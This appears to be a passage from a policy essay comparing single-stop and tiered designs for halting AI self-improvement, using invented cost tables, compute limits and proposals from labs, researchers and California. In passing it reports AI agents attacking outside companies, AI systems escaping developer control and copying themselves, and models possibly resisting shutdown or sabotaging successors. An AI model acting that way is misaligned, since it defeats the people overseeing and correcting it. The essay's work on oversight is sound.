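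A company can weaken a single threshold too. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and conclude, by its own assessment, that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

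The case for easier verification is strongest when the limit is physical. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. They want to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than humans until developers know how to make it safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the limit.

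Verification is easier here because inspectors can count chips, and they could do so for several thresholds as well as for one. Scher and colleagues also set a lower threshold of 10²² calculations, above which a run needs approval and monitoring. This lower threshold is harder to enforce because the same 16 chips could reach it in about a week.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. If software efficiency kept tripling each year, after about four years a training run at the upper limit could produce a model that would take a hundred times as much computing power to train today. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. That restriction would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count.

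A stop based on capability gives up most of this advantage. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* suggests a halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher might need to write a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would decide when a model had reached that threshold. The rule is clear, but two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, some 20 times the longest horizon METR can currently measure reliably, and nobody yet has a measurement tool good enough to enforce it.

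### Thresholds that trigger too late

A hazard can overrun a single threshold as easily as a ladder if people set the threshold too high or take too long to confirm that it has been crossed. OpenAI's slower Critical trigger for AI research requires progress to be five times faster for "several months", which *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* takes to mean six months. Even if the pace never rose above fivefold, nearly three years' worth of progress would build up before the halt.

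A lower threshold helps, but less than it might seem. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, treats AI as very dangerous once it triples a company's pace of software progress compared with 2020 to 2023. It recommends that companies pause earlier, when the pace has doubled, unless they already have strong protections. These include security against theft by a state, reliable checks that AI systems aren't sabotaging the development of their successors, and an outside organisation that approves major decisions.

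The rule requires three years' worth of progress in 18 months so that a few lucky months don't trigger it, but this means a real speed-up takes longer to detect. In the earlier example, where a tenfold speed-up takes 18 months, the pace doubles after 10 months and triples after just over 13. If the pace was steady before the speed-up, the company would first find three years' progress in an 18-month window after about 16 months, when the pace would be more than five times the original.

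Forethought allows a shorter window, one year's progress in six months, if AI is very likely to be the cause. In the same example, this threshold would trigger 19 days before the pace tripled. Forethought recommends measuring every two months, so a company could still find out too late.

The measurements are also poor. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the uncertainty range for one of the best-measured trends in AI efficiency is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a company could double its pace and still be within that range.

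Forethought accepts that the warning fails if progress accelerates suddenly, and adds a test that doesn't depend on past speed. A company might give each new model ten AI research tasks. If the model couldn't complete five of them by itself, the company could argue that the model was very unlikely to speed up research much. A model that passed would trigger a pause while a few employees used it in a controlled trial. The test can give an earlier warning than measuring the pace of progress, but it produces more false alarms.

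### Arguments for tiers

A halt depends on tests, legal powers and agreements that nobody can put in place on the day it is needed. California shows how long the legal part can take. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required large AI developers to build a way to shut down their models. He returned to the idea only in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports.

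A new law would take longer still. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a Californian law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, almost 18 months after the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority, or about three months after the end of a special session with a simple majority. Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, believes AI could begin to do essentially all the work of building its successors by the summer of 2027.

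*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which came out of an expert workshop, estimates that the necessary preparation will take more than two years and warns that governments may need new legal powers. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already run some tests of abilities related to AI research.

Supporters of a single stop can reply that governments should make all these preparations now, without waiting for a tier. That would be better, but politicians have many other problems and usually need a reason to act on this one. In California the reason was a series of attacks. An early tier could give the legislature a reason before anyone is harmed, although the legislature might ignore it.

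A low threshold also risks halting work needlessly. The limit of 10²⁴ calculations is below what was used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and setting it too high could do enormous harm. They accept that a low limit would mean giving up useful AI.

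If a single stop threshold halts AI work that later looks harmless, people will want to raise it. American regulators raised the triggers for stock market halts after trading stopped in October 1997, and the new triggers were too high to halt trading during the 2010 flash crash. A false alarm at a low tier of a ladder disrupts less, so officials are under less pressure to change the trigger.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) tries to avoid needless halts by reserving burdensome measures for very large dangers. A *tripwire* is a capability that triggers a commitment made in advance. If a model has the capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, delaying the model if necessary. Karnofsky looks for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The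 protections must also be hard to build, because a developer could add easy ones immediately.

Tripwires work best if progress is slow enough for developers to improve the tests as they go. In case it isn't, Karnofsky suggests preparing *limit evals*, the hardest tests that developers could run in practice. For a weapons tripwire, an AI model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer would have no practical way to find out, so it should assume that the model had crossed the tripwire.

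### A comparison with invented costs

The better design depends on how likely a fast climb is. Suppose a government can choose between a ladder and a single stop set low enough to work in a fast climb. The costs, in billions of dollars, are invented.

| | Slow climb | Fast climb |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 20 | 500 |
| Single stop | 80 | 60 |

In a slow climb, the ladder leads to losses of 20 from tests, safeguards and short pauses. The single stop leads to losses of 80 because it halts useful work years before there is any danger. In a fast climb, AI advances too quickly for the ladder to respond and does damage of 500. The single stop comes in time and leads to losses of 60, less than in the slow climb because developers would soon have had to stop anyway.

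If *p* is the probability of a fast climb, the expected costs are:

ladder = 20(1 − *p*) + 500*p*

single stop = 80(1 − *p*) + 60*p*

The ladder and the single stop have the same average loss when *p*, the chance of a fast climb, is 12%. Above that, the single stop has the lower average loss. In the 2025 survey on whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, superforecasters gave a chance of 8% and experts a median of 20%. If each group used its figure as *p*, the superforecasters would choose the ladder and the experts would choose the single stop.

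The damage matters even more than the probability. If a fast climb past the ladder did damage of 5,000 instead of 500, the stop would be the better choice once the chance of such a climb exceeded about 1%. Someone who thinks a fast climb could end in human extinction will therefore accept a stop at a much lower probability than someone who expects expensive but repairable cyberattacks.

The choice between a single stop and a ladder also depends on where the stop is set. Suppose the harmful level is 100 and, in a fast climb, the hazard doubles three times before a halt takes effect, reaching eight times the level that triggered the stop. The stop in the example was at 10. In the next table, the stop moves but the ladder stays the same, and the costs are again invented.

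| Stop set at | Level reached in a fast climb | Cost in a slow climb | Cost in a fast climb | Stop is better than the ladder if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 150 | 60 | above 23% |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 60 | above 12% |
| 25 | 200 | 50 | 380 | above 20% |
| 60 | 480 | 30 | 500 | never |

In this example, moving the stop from 10 to 5 adds no safety and nearly doubles the losses from a slow climb. At 25, the halt comes too late to prevent most of the damage. At 60, the stop does no better than the ladder in a fast climb and leads to greater losses in a slow one, so a government that would set its stop that high, perhaps to win over developers, would do better to keep its tiers.

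The government could also keep the ladder and add a rate trigger that halts work at 10 only if AI is climbing quickly. If the trigger classifies the speed correctly nine times out of ten, the average loss is 26 in a slow climb and 104 in a fast one, which beats both simpler designs when *p* is between about 1.5% and 55%. If the trigger is right only six times out of ten, that range shrinks to between about 8% and 17%, so the combination is attractive mainly when someone can measure speed well.

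### Making the work wait

An AI training run needs an operator to keep thousands of computers running and to start each new stage, so developers can build hold points into the run. The example instead treats AI as if it moved up the levels without help, as a fire does.

With an ordinary trigger, work continues while officials decide, and each day of delay takes the model further past the threshold. At a hold point, work stops until they decide, so delay costs the developer money but the model doesn't improve in the meantime. The model can still cross a threshold during the stage just before the hold, which is a reason to keep the stages short.

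Suppose research is moving at ten times today's pace, so that a 3-month training run brings 30 months' worth of progress. Five holds would divide the run into six stages, each bringing five months' worth. If every check took 25 days, as OpenAI's investigation of Astra did, the run would take about seven months instead of three. If every check took two days, the holds would add only ten days. Developers would have a strong incentive to make checks faster, and also easier to pass.

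Independent assessors reduce that problem but don't remove it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The state's advisers suggest that officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

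At a hold point, work stops until someone approves its continuation. A proposed California initiative would introduce a weaker check. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* describes a commission that would receive notice before a company expanded an AI system's capabilities and could delay the expansion in limited circumstances. The expansion could go ahead unless the commission acted to stop it.

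A hold can also create problems for later, as China's trading halts did in 2016. If a company stopped training for six months but continued its research, and software efficiency was tripling each year, its next run would start with methods about 1.7 times as efficient. That run might produce a bigger jump than the one the company had held back. A long hold on training therefore needs some limit on research or an extra check when training resumes.

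Hold points bind only those who agree to them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. Forethought recommends that each company commit to a maximum speed of development but allows it to go faster if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception is understandable, because a pause that hands the lead to a reckless rival might make everyone less safe, but it also means that one reckless company could release all the others from their promises.

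Assessors can't pause work they don't know about. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much AI research companies have automated or how much computing power AI-run experiments use. A company may also not know what its own systems are doing. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes that OpenAI did not detect the July attack until one of the targets began tracking it.

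Once an AI system is acting outside its developer's control, a halt to new training does little to contain it. The system may have copied itself to other computers, and people would have to find and shut down each copy. Existing models also remain a risk after a halt, just as a reactor still needs cooling after its control rods drop. The halt prevents a more capable model, but people can still steal or misuse the current one.

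Hold points are most useful for large training runs by monitored developers. They are hard to add once a race has begun, because the first developer to wait loses ground to the others.

### What people have proposed

The safety cases that OpenAI has called for would create hold points during leading reinforcement learning runs. Combined with the common capability thresholds that OpenAI has proposed for the industry, these hold points would form a ladder on which AI could not move up a level until assessors had finished their work, provided that the assessors could tell which level it had reached.

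Other proposals are less complete. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* sets two thresholds for AI systems that do AI research, but they are intended as communication tools rather than triggers for action. They could help governments and companies discuss the same degree of automation, but neither would oblige anyone to stop.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, started its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* with a grant of $875,000. It is looking for thresholds that people could act on, along with ways to monitor AI systems and escalate concerns. At the launch, the institute said there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring.

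In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish ordinary AI development from true self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The distinction matters because programmers have long used AI to help build AI, so a threshold that counted every such use would have been crossed long ago.

California's plan goes furthest towards giving a government the power to stop AI work. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the plan, under which the state would set minimum safety standards and licensed evaluators would check companies during training, development and use. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to improve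 AI.

The shutdown power has a high threshold. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. These conditions protect developers from needless halts, but they also make the power unsuitable as the main defence when a hazard escalates quickly, because evidence of an imminent catastrophe may arrive too late.

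Wiblin reports that each company would need a tested shutdown plan and would have to look for ways it could fail, such as a model resisting, a model copying itself elsewhere or an outsider gaining access to the controls. Companies would report most serious incidents within two days instead of 15, including any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody.

The cap could take effect much earlier. Companies would report every quarter how much of their computing power went to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could limit that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Lowering the share could slow the acceleration of research and make every later tier last longer. But quarterly reports might be too infrequent. In the earlier example, research went from four to eight times its starting pace in 11 weeks, so the whole increase could happen between two reports. The law would also need to define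 AI research so that companies couldn't avoid the cap by relabelling their work.

None of this is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted bills and that Newsom wants lawmakers to pass them before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed most of the plan, but Wiblin points out that Becerra did not mention the cap.

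| Proposal | Trigger | Response | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Software progress at twice its 2020–23 pace, or a pass in a test of AI research | Pause unless strong protections are in place | Single stop with two triggers |
| *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* | METR time horizon of two months | Halt | Single stop |
| Karnofsky | Any of six capabilities, including automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Delay until protections are in place | Separate conditional stops |
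| Scher and colleagues | 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations in training | Approval and monitoring, then a ban | Mixture |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Each leading reinforcement learning run | No further training without a safety case | Hold points |
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* | Two degrees of AI-run research | None prescribed | Markers without responses |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Not yet chosen | Monitoring and escalation | Ladder in preparation |
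| California | Unacceptable risk from AI-run research, or an imminent catastrophe | Cap, or emergency shutdown | Mixture |

Scher and colleagues would also introduce their agreement in stages, but these are steps towards a ban. Governments could take each step as soon as they had the political will, without waiting for the danger to rise.

A recent measurement at Anthropic could already test several of these designs. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had also told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

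The finding is disputed. Anthropic removed much of the data from the public version, and some critics attribute the gains to its rapidly growing spending on computers. Forethought's trigger counts only software progress and uses an earlier baseline, so METR's figure does not settle whether Anthropic has reached it. If Anthropic's software progress had met the 18-month test, Forethought would want at least a temporary pause while the company investigated the cause, whereas Anthropic's own policy would call for a public report.

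Hyperdimensional supports laws to keep people in real control of AI development, but warns that fear of self-improvement could lead governments to restrict ordinary uses of AI in research and block progress in medicine. A stop at twofold acceleration would test that concern immediately, because a leading company may already be close to that threshold.
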